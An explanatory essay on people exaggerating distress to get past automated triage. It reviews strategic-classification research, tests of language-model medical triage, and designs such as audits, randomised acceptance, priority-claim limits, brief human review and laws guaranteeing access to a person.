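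In a study of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher cut-off placed a greater burden on creditworthy black borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume what it takes to raise one.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an institution that knows some people need more effort than others to raise their scores, but must apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose the help desk wants to admit everyone whose natural expression is above 6 and no one else. Fluent writers need 1 unit of effort per point and can add up to 2 points, while people who struggle to write need 2 units per point and can add only 1. A threshold of 8 would sort the fluent writers perfectly, and a threshold of 7 would sort the struggling writers perfectly.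 With a single threshold of 7.5, a fluent writer with a natural expression of 5.6 can get through, but a struggling writer at 6.4 can't.

Hu and colleagues prove that a sensible institution's mistakes are always to accept people who find gaming easy and refuse people who find it hard. The institution can only choose the balance between these two errors, so a desk that worries more about false refusals will move its threshold towards 7.

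Helping struggling writers to exaggerate can backfire. Suppose the desk has set its threshold at 7, then gives them a free tool that lets them gain each point with as little effort as everyone else. The desk can now raise its threshold to 8 and sort everyone perfectly. The same struggling writers get in as before, but one who starts at 6.5 needs 1.5 units of effort instead of 1. Fluent writers also have to work harder, some of them no longer get in, and no customer is better off. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can hurt both groups in this way and benefit only the institution.

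Later researchers have tried to reduce the disparity. A common fairness rule requires a system to accept the same share of each group, but Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that one group may still need more effort than another to game the system. If a system accepts half of each group, the rejected members of one group may be just short of the threshold while those of the other are far below it. They limited the difference in effort directly, which reduced the effort the minority group needed in tests on two real financial datasets.

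*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty for social harm when training a classifier, so an institution can choose how much accuracy to give up. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives an example in which a decision-maker that adjusts its preferences greatly reduces both unfairness and gaming, with only a slight loss to itself. Keswani and Celis's method relies on knowing which group people belong to and how hard it is for them to change their features, and a help desk rarely knows either.

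### Distress that doesn't register

Emotion detectors can underrate how upset a whole group of people is. Bohacek and Schulz's call-routing design judges annoyance partly by how loudly and quickly a caller speaks. Parkinson's disease often makes people's voices quieter and flatter, and someone speaking a second language may talk slowly however upset they are. Cultures also differ in how openly people show anger. Keswani and Celis mention biased sentiment-analysis tools as one reason minority groups find it harder to be heard on social media, but they don't measure the bias.

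An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem. If a detector scores 5% of customers one point too low and everyone else correctly, its average error is only 0.05 points. Yet at a threshold of 8, three quarters of other urgent customers can get through, while only half of the urgent customers in that 5% can, even if they exaggerate as much as is worthwhile.

Human triage also favours people who are good at showing distress. Valasaki, Carter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 75 patients with long-term conditions and 28 GPs and nurses in England for *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis*. They concluded that phone triage favours patients who can convincingly perform pain or fear, because staff can't see them and rely on tone of voice. Online forms favour people who are comfortable with technology and write concisely.

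Before contacting the practice, many patients asked themselves whether a symptom was serious enough to bother a GP. One patient with Parkinson's disease worried about "making a bit of a fuss" over something that might just be the Parkinson's. Some clinicians also regarded patients with anxiety or depression as hypochondriacs and attributed their physical symptoms to anxiety. The study had no comparison group without long-term conditions and often didn't report what happened after a consultation, so it can't show how many diagnoses came late for these reasons.

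Someone who plays down a symptom at first may find it hard to correct that impression later. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested how language models judged urgency as conversations between nurses and patients unfolded, using 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians. The models relied too heavily on the patient's opening complaint, and further evidence didn't improve their judgement. A patient who opens with "a bit of a stomach ache" and mentions vomiting blood only when asked could therefore get a lower priority than one who mentions the blood first.

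### Medical advice that changes with the wording

Language models can give different advice to two patients who describe the same symptoms in different styles. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message*, using 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, hesitant wording or dramatic language. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model designed for medicine.

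Models sometimes answer the same message differently, so the figures below show the increase over that normal variation, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Advice changed to managing at home | Wrong advice to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
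| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, making the models more likely to tell patients to stay at home. For most of the changes, the models also more often wrongly advised women than men against seeing a clinician. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a company that checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the altered messages led to 7 to 9 percent more suggestions to manage at home. In the study, that range is how much more often the advice changed in either direction, and suggestions to manage at home rose by about 5 points. A small Llama model wrote the dramatic and hesitant versions of the messages and also classified the answers, so it may have introduced errors.

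But the follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that five other models were more likely than ten practising doctors to recommend unnecessary care. Changes in wording often made this worse. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. Dramatic language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate on the original messages, but no change in wording lowered its accuracy by more than 3.6 points.

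Some of the rewriting may have altered the case itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, averaged over all the changes in tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

The two studies don't settle whether drama helps or hurts a patient. The earlier models were more likely to send a dramatic patient home, while the later ones tended towards unnecessary care, which would reward exaggeration. The answer probably depends on the model, and patients rarely know which one they are using. Neither study tested any of the leading models of late 2026.

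### The test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, including how urgently to seek care. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three doctors used medical guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, for 960 exchanges in total.

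ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. It was also much more likely to give less urgent advice when symptoms were played down in the scenario. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, which would raise a 5% chance of less urgent advice to about 38%. Race and gender had no significant effect.

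The test also covered a notice that directs users at risk of suicide to a crisis line. The notice appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the notice reliably followed vague, passive statements about suicidal thoughts, but usually failed to appear when a user described a specific plan and also gave normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results are no evidence that someone won't carry out a suicide plan.

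The finding about emergencies is less secure than the headline suggests. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% figure comes from only four scenarios. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of the 64 exchanges about them, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. A doctor who audited replies for their study disagreed that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department immediately.

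Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four scenarios to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original exam-style prompt, 17% of the answers weren't urgent enough. That rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages by picking one of four letters, 21% of the answers weren't urgent enough.

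All the free-text answers scored as failures told the patient to get seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 scenarios, 60% of free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report, such as a glucose reading. A test that stops after one message can't show what would happen next. But the researchers didn't retest ChatGPT Health, and they used only one version of each scenario, so they haven't shown that it is safe. Their criticism doesn't apply to the suicide notice, which is a feature of ChatGPT Health and not of the models they tested.

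In a larger test, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues found serious errors in two other tools (*Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, November 2026). They used 10,030 cases from hospital emergency records to test a language model with instructions and a tool that also had a set of rules. The first rated 13.1% of patients as less urgent than their records did, and the second 29.8%. The tool with rules was less safe, even though it gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case.

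Both tools did worst with the sickest patients. Among patients who belonged at the most urgent of five levels, the first tool rated 67% too low, almost always by one level. The second rated 85% too low, and rated 45% at least two levels too low. Heerschap and colleagues didn't assess people who can't communicate well in text, for whom the errors could easily be worse.

### When a detector looks for fakes

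Instead of raising its threshold, a company could try to detect people who fake distress. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help and 10% of them are faking. A detector catches 80% of the fakers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 80 fakers and 90 genuine people, so 90 of the 170 people it flags, or 53%, are telling the truth.

Genuine people outnumber fakers by nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false accusations. Even with the same detector, the share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common faking is.

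| Share of people faking | Fakers flagged | Genuine people flagged | Share of flagged people who are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 86% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 23% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |

A company therefore has to know how common faking is before it can tell how likely a flagged person is to be faking, and reliable figures for triage are lacking. Staff who deal with obvious fakers every day may overestimate how many there are, and so trust the detector too much. If 10% of people fake, the company would have to cut the share of genuine people it flags from 10% to about 1% before nine out of ten flagged people were fakers. Any penalty for faking would also fall on the genuine people who were flagged.

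Some genuine people may also be falsely flagged more often than others. Suppose 100 of the 900 genuine people naturally write in a dramatic style, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them but only 7.5% of the rest. It still flags 90 genuine people, or 10%, but the dramatic writers receive a third of the false flags despite being only a ninth of the group. If each contact is independent, a dramatic writer who contacts the service five times has an 83% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 32% for other genuine people.

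### When doing nothing is worse

A company that ignores faking also harms people in real need, because fakers take up their places. *ELICITED* (2026), a study of how AI systems question emergency patients, notes that rating a patient as more urgent than they are can take staff, treatment space and equipment away from other patients. Those other patients are easy to overlook because they wait longer but have no wrongful refusal to complain about.

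Which harm is greater depends first on how scarce help is. Suppose the company turns away everyone the detector flags and chooses at random among the rest if it can't serve them all.

| Places for the 1,000 people | Genuine people served without the detector | Genuine people served with it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | about 488 |
| 900 | 810 | 810 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 810 |

With 500 places, the detector helps more people in real need than it hurts, even though most of the people it flags are in real need. With 900 places, the same number of people in real need are served with or without the detector. With 1,000 places, there is room for everyone, so the detector's only effect is to turn away 90 people who needed help.

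The table treats all genuine people as equally in need. With 500 places, the 90 genuine people the detector flags lose a total of 45 places, and the other genuine people gain about 83. If the flagged people needed help more than about 1.8 times as much as the others, the detector would do more harm than good. That could happen if the people in the greatest distress sound the least believable.

It also matters whether the same people are turned away every time. Without the detector, a person in real need has a 50% chance of a place each day, and only a 3% chance of missing out five days in a row. But someone whose ordinary way of speaking always triggers the detector will miss out every day.

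## Designs that make exaggeration pay less

A company can make faking less worthwhile instead of working out who is faking. One way is to give detected emotion less weight. Other designs make exaggeration less likely to work, harder to do or riskier to try, but most also burden some people in real need.

### Keeping the criteria secret

Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy was unreliable because rules leak. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) ask whether secrecy would help even if the current rule never leaked. In their model, people know only the institution's past rules and respond to a weighted average that favors recent ones. The weights depend on a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, people respond almost entirely to the latest rule they have seen, and when it is near 1, they weigh all past rules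 almost equally. Shao, Xie and Yang prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the institution's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The extra mistakes come from people who still try to satisfy the old rule. Suppose a support desk used to escalate messages that contained "urgent" and now escalates messages that name the fault. A customer names the fault in her first draft, which would get through. But she has heard that "urgent" works, so she replaces the description with a plea that uses the word, and the desk doesn't escalate her message. The better rule will keep causing wrong refusals until customers forget the old one.

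Secrecy also makes it harder for the desk to learn from its mistakes. If the rule is public, someone who can't meet it has no reason to change their message, so when the desk wrongly refuses them, it can learn from what they naturally wrote. If the rule is secret, people have to guess, and even those with no chance of meeting it may rewrite their messages. The desk then can't tell which of several original messages a text came from, and its mistakes can multiply by the number of originals that people could have turned into that text.

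These worst-case results assume that the institution doesn't randomise, that it learns the right answer after every decision, and that some rule would classify everyone correctly once people responded to it. An institution that used this perfect rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it hid the rule. Hiding a rule is therefore dangerous when the rule keeps changing, as a triage system's rule does when the company retrains it.

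People in an emergency may be contacting a service for the first time, and they are the least likely to have heard tips on getting past the triage. A service could publish which facts justify escalation and keep its scoring private. Asking people to say if they have no heating, for example, helps those without heating describe their need in terms the system can use. Announcing that the word "desperate" adds two points would mostly help people who exaggerate.

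### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A fixed threshold makes a small exaggeration very valuable to anyone just below it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that an institution can remove this incentive by making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with an applicant's score. In their example, half of the applicants are qualified, and faking a qualification uses up half the benefit of being accepted. If the institution accepts everyone who looks qualified and no one else, all the unqualified applicants fake it and half of the decisions are wrong. If it also accepts a random half of those who look unqualified, faking raises an applicant's chance only from 50% to 100%. The applicant then gains no more than faking uses up, so nobody fakes and 75% of the decisions are right.

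The same idea works at the help desk with 75 slots, where a slot adds 2 to a person's payoff and each point of exaggeration subtracts 1. Nobody gains by exaggerating if each extra point adds no more than 50 percentage points to the chance of getting a slot. The desk can let that chance rise steadily from zero at a score of 5.45 to 100% at 7.45, which fills the 75 slots on average.

| Rule | Urgent users who get a slot | Effort urgent users spend exaggerating | Net benefit to urgent users |
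|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 6 | about 19 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Threshold of 8 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Gradually rising chance | about 64 | 0 | about 127 |

The gradual rule serves fewer urgent users than a threshold of 8 but leaves them better off as a group, because none of them wastes effort. It also treats people who can't exaggerate the same as everyone else. If 40% of users can't exaggerate, a threshold of 8 serves only 55 urgent users.

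Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this result. They measure efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend changing their features. Under mild assumptions about how much effort changes take, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features is at least as efficient as every other rule. The proof covers only a single feature, such as one urgency score.

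The desk has to know how much effort exaggeration takes. If language models halved that effort and the desk kept the same rule, everyone with a natural expression above about 3.5 would exaggerate to 7.45. The desk would then be choosing at random among about 480 people, and only about 16 urgent users would get a slot. Spreading the rise over four points instead of two would stop the exaggeration again, but only about 52 urgent users would get a slot.

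The desk also has to stick to the random rule it promised. Once nobody exaggerates, staff can see everyone's honest score, and they would do better that day by taking the 75 people who score above 6. If users expect this, they will start exaggerating again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness.

They suggest blurring the information with noise instead. If unqualified applicants look qualified half the time anyway, a fixed rule gets the same 75% of decisions right, and the institution can't go back on it because it never sees the precise features. Noise can also be fairer. In another of their examples, two groups are equally qualified but one finds faking easier. The best single threshold is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group finds faking easier or harder. With enough noise, nobody fakes and the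 rule is equally accurate for both groups.

Random selection also has practical drawbacks. Someone with a 30% chance who can submit a request five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once, so the desk would have to draw only once per problem. And a lottery is hard to defend when a wrong refusal could kill someone. Under the gradual rule, an urgent user with a score of 6.5 fails to reach a human about half the time.

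### Asking for facts instead of feelings

Emergency call-takers look for facts that matter regardless of the caller's tone. The Swedish study *Barriers and opportunities in assessing calls to emergency medical communication centre* counted a call as following the protocol if it produced any information about the patient's breathing and consciousness. The researchers rated the caller's emotion separately, on a five-point scale from normal conversation to hysteria.

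Emotion has some value as evidence. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, cites research in which dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest most often when callers were yelling or hysterical. It also cites a study that found a calm caller can give false reassurance, and callers were generally calm. Asking "Is she breathing normally?" is useful whether the caller is calm or hysterical.

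Nearly everyone in need can answer a good question at once, and few others can answer it convincingly. When users exaggerate to reach a threshold of 6, the desk passes 100 urgent users and 300 routine ones, and about 19 urgent users get a slot. If the desk adds a question that 90% of urgent users can answer and only 10% of routine users can answer convincingly by bluffing, 90 urgent users and 30 routine ones pass, and about 56 urgent users get a slot.

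The other 10 urgent users fail because they can't answer. This is a serious problem in emergencies, when people may be too frightened to explain or may not have seen what happened. According to the systematic review, relatives could describe events adequately in only 54% of cases. An unanswered question should therefore lead to a simpler question or a person, never straight to a refusal.

Asking for facts can also lead people to lie instead of exaggerate, and the software in Priest's study would have rewarded those lies. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) prove in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* that if people lose nothing by lying and nobody checks, a published scoring rule keeps everyone honest only if it ignores everything people report about themselves.

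The rule would then have to rely on records. A bank can see that an account is frozen, and a software company can see that a server is down. But a landlord can't see a leak, and a clinic has no records for a patient who has just arrived in the country. A system that relies only on records will favour people whose lives are well documented.

Live video is another way to check what callers say. In a national survey of medical dispatchers, *Medical dispatchers' experience with live video during emergency calls*, all the ambulance dispatchers agreed that video improved communication, including by reducing conflicts with callers. Dispatchers also reported that it made them less dependent on what callers said. Callers who can't send video would still have to rely on words.

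### Making people wait or work for help

Long waits and tedious forms discourage people who don't much want help. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such hurdles ordeals. Suppose a benefit would add 100 units to one person's wellbeing and 10 to another's. A hurdle that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units deters only the second person, because the first still gains 89. Eyal and Herlitz list waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples in health care.

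Ordeals work only if they burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, relative to what each group stands to gain. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of an insurance programme that covers treatment only in hospital. Most very sick patients want to be there anyway, so the rule mainly deters others. But a young girl with viral encephalitis preferred to be at home, and Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

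The condition often fails in triage. A worker may lose her job over an hour on hold, while someone whose phone can monitor the call for him is barely inconvenienced.

Emergency departments show how well waiting sorts patients in practice. *Factors Associated with Patients Leaving Without Being Seen* (Odorizzi, Blais-Amyot and colleagues, 2025) covers 170,536 visits to an Ottawa hospital over two years. In 9.1% of them, the patient left before seeing a doctor.

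| Triage level | Share of patients who left unseen | Share of everyone who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 18.0% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 13.5% | 7.8% |

Patients with less urgent problems were more likely to leave, as the theory predicts, but the filter was weak. The second most urgent level had far more patients than the least urgent one, so more than twice as many left from it, about 2,800. Leaving also depended on things unrelated to need. In the evening, 14.4% of patients left, compared with 5.4% during the day.

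It is less clear whether waiting drives away poorer patients in particular. *Beyond Wait Times* (O'Leary, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,221 visits in which patients left a hospital in Saint John, Canada, without being seen. Of the visits where the neighbourhood's income level was known, 32.9% came from the poorest areas and 12.5% from the richest. But people on low incomes use emergency departments more, and the study had no data on patients who stayed, so it can't show that poorer patients are more likely to leave. Patients from every income group had waited about five hours. Only 1.5% of those who left had high-acuity problems, a far smaller share than in Ottawa, so the harm may vary a lot between hospitals.

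Some people who leave need care. Patients who leave emergency departments without being seen or during treatment return more often than those whom doctors have seen and discharged, though evidence on later hospital stays and deaths is mixed (Mataloni, Colais and colleagues, 2018, *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment*).

Waits meant to deter exaggeration can also encourage it. In a ranked queue, people who exaggerate successfully wait less than everyone else, so they gain more when the ordinary wait is longer, as some emergency patients in South Africa found.

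### Auditing claims and penalising false ones

A service can let people through on their word and check some of their claims later. Estornell and colleagues designed their audit model with social services in mind, especially housing for homeless people. An agency combines its own records with what clients report. It announces how it will choose whom to audit, and its caseworkers can then check answers by, for example, interviewing people who know the client. A client whom they catch lying loses the place and pays a penalty. If the place is worth 1, the penalty is c and the chance of an audit is q, a false claim that wins a place gains the client

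1 − (1 + c)q

on average.

Suppose a user nets 1 by exaggerating, but if audited loses that 1 along with the place and pays a penalty c of 4. If a share q of escalations is audited, the average gain from exaggerating is 1 − 5q. Auditing one escalation in ten halves the gain, and auditing one in five removes it. At the help desk with 75 slots, auditing one in five means 15 audits a day.

The auditor should choose at random among everyone who could have gained by lying, and skip people whose records confirm their claims. Estornell and colleagues prove that this policy is best when everyone above a threshold gets help. If auditors concentrated on one type of claim, people would switch to another. When places are limited, the best policy is harder to find because one person's chances depend on what everyone else reports. But randomly auditing the people who win places is enough if (1 + c)q is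 at least 1. This condition holds with 15 audits at the help desk.

Estornell and colleagues assume that auditors never make mistakes, but real auditors sometimes penalise honest users by mistake. The table below assumes that auditors catch every exaggerator but also wrongly penalise 10% of the honest users they check.

| Share of escalations audited | Exaggerator's average gain | Honest users wrongly penalised, per 75 | Their combined loss |
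|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| One in five | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| All | −4 | 7.5 | 37.5 |

Auditing more than one escalation in five deters nobody else, so the extra audits only harm honest users. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves this for a simple model, provided that auditing is worthwhile at all. If auditors caught only 80% of exaggerators, the desk would have to audit one escalation in four, and wrongful penalties would also rise.

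A company could save money by auditing less often and penalizing more heavily. A loss of 50 with one audit in 50 deters exaggeration as well as a loss of 5 with one audit in five. It produces a tenth as many wrongful penalties, but each is ten times as large. If the harm of a penalty grows with the square of its size, as when a large loss ruins somebody, honest users suffer ten times as much harm in total. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a company that doesn't bear this harm will choose severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who cares about the falsely accused will choose mild penalties and frequent audits.

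Audits also have to be public to deter anyone, which is another argument against complete secrecy. An auditor can find out whether a payment failed but not whether a customer was really furious, so a desk that uses audits should base escalation on claims it can check.

Penalties are the hardest part to carry over to triage. A clinic can't fine a patient for overstating chest pain, and if it moves them to the back of the queue next time, it may delay care for a real heart attack. Fear of a penalty could also keep honest people from asking for help. Someone who will never use the service again has only the present request to lose.

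### Limiting how often people can claim priority

People who use a service repeatedly can be honest about which of their problems matter most, even if they would exaggerate any one of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, explain this with a vote between two options. A voter who could say "I care a lot" would always say it. But if there are two votes and the voter can say it only once, they have every reason to say it about the one they care about more.

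Jackson and Sonnenschein's general method gives each person a budget of claims that matches how often each level of need normally occurs. The economist Robert Townsend had earlier shown the benefit of limiting how often someone can claim a bad year. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked problems grows, the share of false claims falls towards zero, without any payments or audits. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a detail in the definition of truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

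A software company could give five priority claims a month to a business customer who sends 20 requests a month, about a quarter of them urgent. The customer won't want to waste a claim on a minor fault, but some months bring more than five urgent problems. If each request independently has a 25% chance of being urgent, the shortfall depends on how many requests each allotment of claims covers.

| Requests covered | Priority claims | Urgent requests left without a claim |
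|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32% |
| 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 50 | about 5% |

People who contact a service only once have no reason to save a claim for later, so all of them would use it, including those with minor problems. This design therefore does not help in one-time emergencies.

It also fails people whose needs recur. The proof assumes that problems are independent and that the designer knows how often each level of need occurs. Neither assumption holds for illness, because one bad week often leads to another and some patients are much sicker than average. A patient who needs urgent care on 15 of 20 occasions would run out of claims after five. The clinic could give sicker patients more claims, but if it judged sickness by past requests, patients would have a reason to ask more often. Guo and Horner observe that when money is ruled out, linking future decisions to present ones is the only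 way to get truthful information. They list attention among the goods that such limits apply to, but add that future demand for these goods is often hard to foresee.

### A brief human look before refusal

A service that can't punish false claims can check more requests before it decides. Without a penalty, the gain from a false claim is 1 − q, where q is the chance that the claim is checked. If lying has no other drawback, the service must check every claim to remove that gain. The checks can be short. For example, a staff member might spend a minute reading a request that the software is about to refuse, perhaps with the person's record open.

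This can correct refusals where a human would see the need but the software missed it, as with the texter who was walking towards a bridge. It can also help people who write calmly, misspell a key phrase or describe a serious problem in unusual words. It won't help people who leave out the important symptom, and it can't reach anyone who gave up before sending the request.

When 40% of users can't or won't exaggerate, the help desk's threshold of 8 serves 55 urgent users and leaves 20 slots empty. Suppose staff also briefly read every request that scores between 6 and 8, and accept 80% of the urgent ones and 5% of the routine ones. For a routine user, a 5% chance of a slot is worth exaggerating by at most 0.1 points. Only the 15 routine users within 0.1 points of 6 have reason to exaggerate, and some of them can't. Most urgent users between 6 and 8 can stop exaggerating, because an honest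 message now gives them an 80% chance of a slot.

Staff would read about 68 requests a day, and nearly all 75 slots would go to urgent users. If reading each request takes a minute and a full slot takes 12, the reading uses about six slots, so the desk serves about 69 urgent users instead of 55. Reading all 945 requests refused under the threshold would take almost 16 hours.

The result depends on staff being willing to reject routine requests. If they accept half of the ones they read, far more routine users will exaggerate to reach 6, and only about 48 urgent users will get a slot. That is worse than having no human review, even before counting the time staff spend reading. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and reject urgent requests. At Metro, the English practice, a human looked at every request, but doctors sometimes had to guess whether an alarming description was true.

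A brief look is also much less than an unconditional right to a human agent, since the person asking may never speak to anyone.

### Which designs suit which settings

The right design depends on how serious a mistake could be, how often the same people come back, and how easily staff can check their claims.

| Setting | Stakes | Repeat use | Ease of checking | Designs that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
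| Emergency calls | Very high | Usually rare | Hard before help arrives | Simple factual questions, with video where possible |
| Requests to a GP | Sometimes high | Common | Partly possible from records | Factual questions and a brief human look |
| Housing for homeless people | High | Rare | Partly possible from shared records | Clear questions, and audits that correct answers without punishing people |
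| Support for business software | Usually moderate | Frequent | Easy from system logs | Record checks and limited priority claims |
| Refunds and complaints | Usually low | Occasional | Partly possible from accounts | Record checks and audits, with chance deciding minor cases |
| Reports about posts | Varied | Frequent for some users | Often possible by viewing the post | A brief human look and audits of frequent reporters |

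Emergency services and hospitals already use factual questions, and waiting filters their patients whether or not they intend it. The studies of both looked at real triage, but they measured how well staff recognised emergencies and which patients left, not how much people exaggerated. Staff at some GP practices and the DWP read requests or software flags, but nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces exaggeration.

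The results on secrecy, randomised rules, audits with penalties and limited priority claims are theoretical. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also simulated audits, but with invented users.

A service could fairly easily test a brief human review. It could have staff read a random half of the requests its software was about to refuse, then compare what happened to people in the two halves. For emergency calls, it could judge each decision against the ambulance crew's first assessment. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* used that standard to compare calls handled with and without support from a nurse.

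## Guaranteeing a route to a person

A customer who could reach a person by asking would have no reason to swear at a phone menu or pretend to cancel an account. Some governments now want companies to offer this option, mainly to stop "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps answering without helping. Their rules would also remove a common motive for exaggerating.

### New York City's proposed rule

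New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication, Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. It would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

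Companies would have to make clear at the start that the customer isn't dealing with a human. Customers might then fake emotion less but find it easier to lie, judging by *Chatbots in Disguise* and Kim and colleagues' studies.

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a route to a person in which a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", would put the customer in line for a human and give them an estimated wait. If a business offered no route to human help, the city would presume that it was acting deceptively and unconscionably unless the business showed otherwise.

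The rule doesn't guarantee a conversation, because a business could offer one of seven alternatives when no staff are available or the line is unreasonably long. These include a contact form, a callback within a stated time, or just the hours when staff are on duty. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly, but a company could comply at its busiest times by giving out an email address.

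Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer to a human, and how many involved customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a check on the first, because a customer who gives up can look like one whose problem the bot solved, but it misses anyone who never comes back. According to the summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative, but wouldn't show whether the person fixed the problem.

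Violators would owe restitution to the customers they harmed, plus fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. At Gartner's median costs, a company saves $525 by keeping 45 contacts away from its employees. The fines would therefore be heavy if the city counted every trapped customer as a violation, but trivial for a large company otherwise.

The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and is taking comments until 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). The proposed rule may still change, and companies would get a transition period once it took effect.

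### California, Spain and Congress

California's governor signed AB 1609 three weeks before New York's administration made a similar proposal, which it calls the first of its kind in the country. Spain also has its own law, and a bill is before the US Congress.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a customer who asks for a person would get |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's rule | Proposed | A place in line with an estimated wait, or an alternative at busy times |
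| California's AB 1609 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service | In force, with a grace period that ends in late December 2026 | A person, with 95% of calls answered within three minutes on average |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 but not passed | A transfer to a person in the United States |

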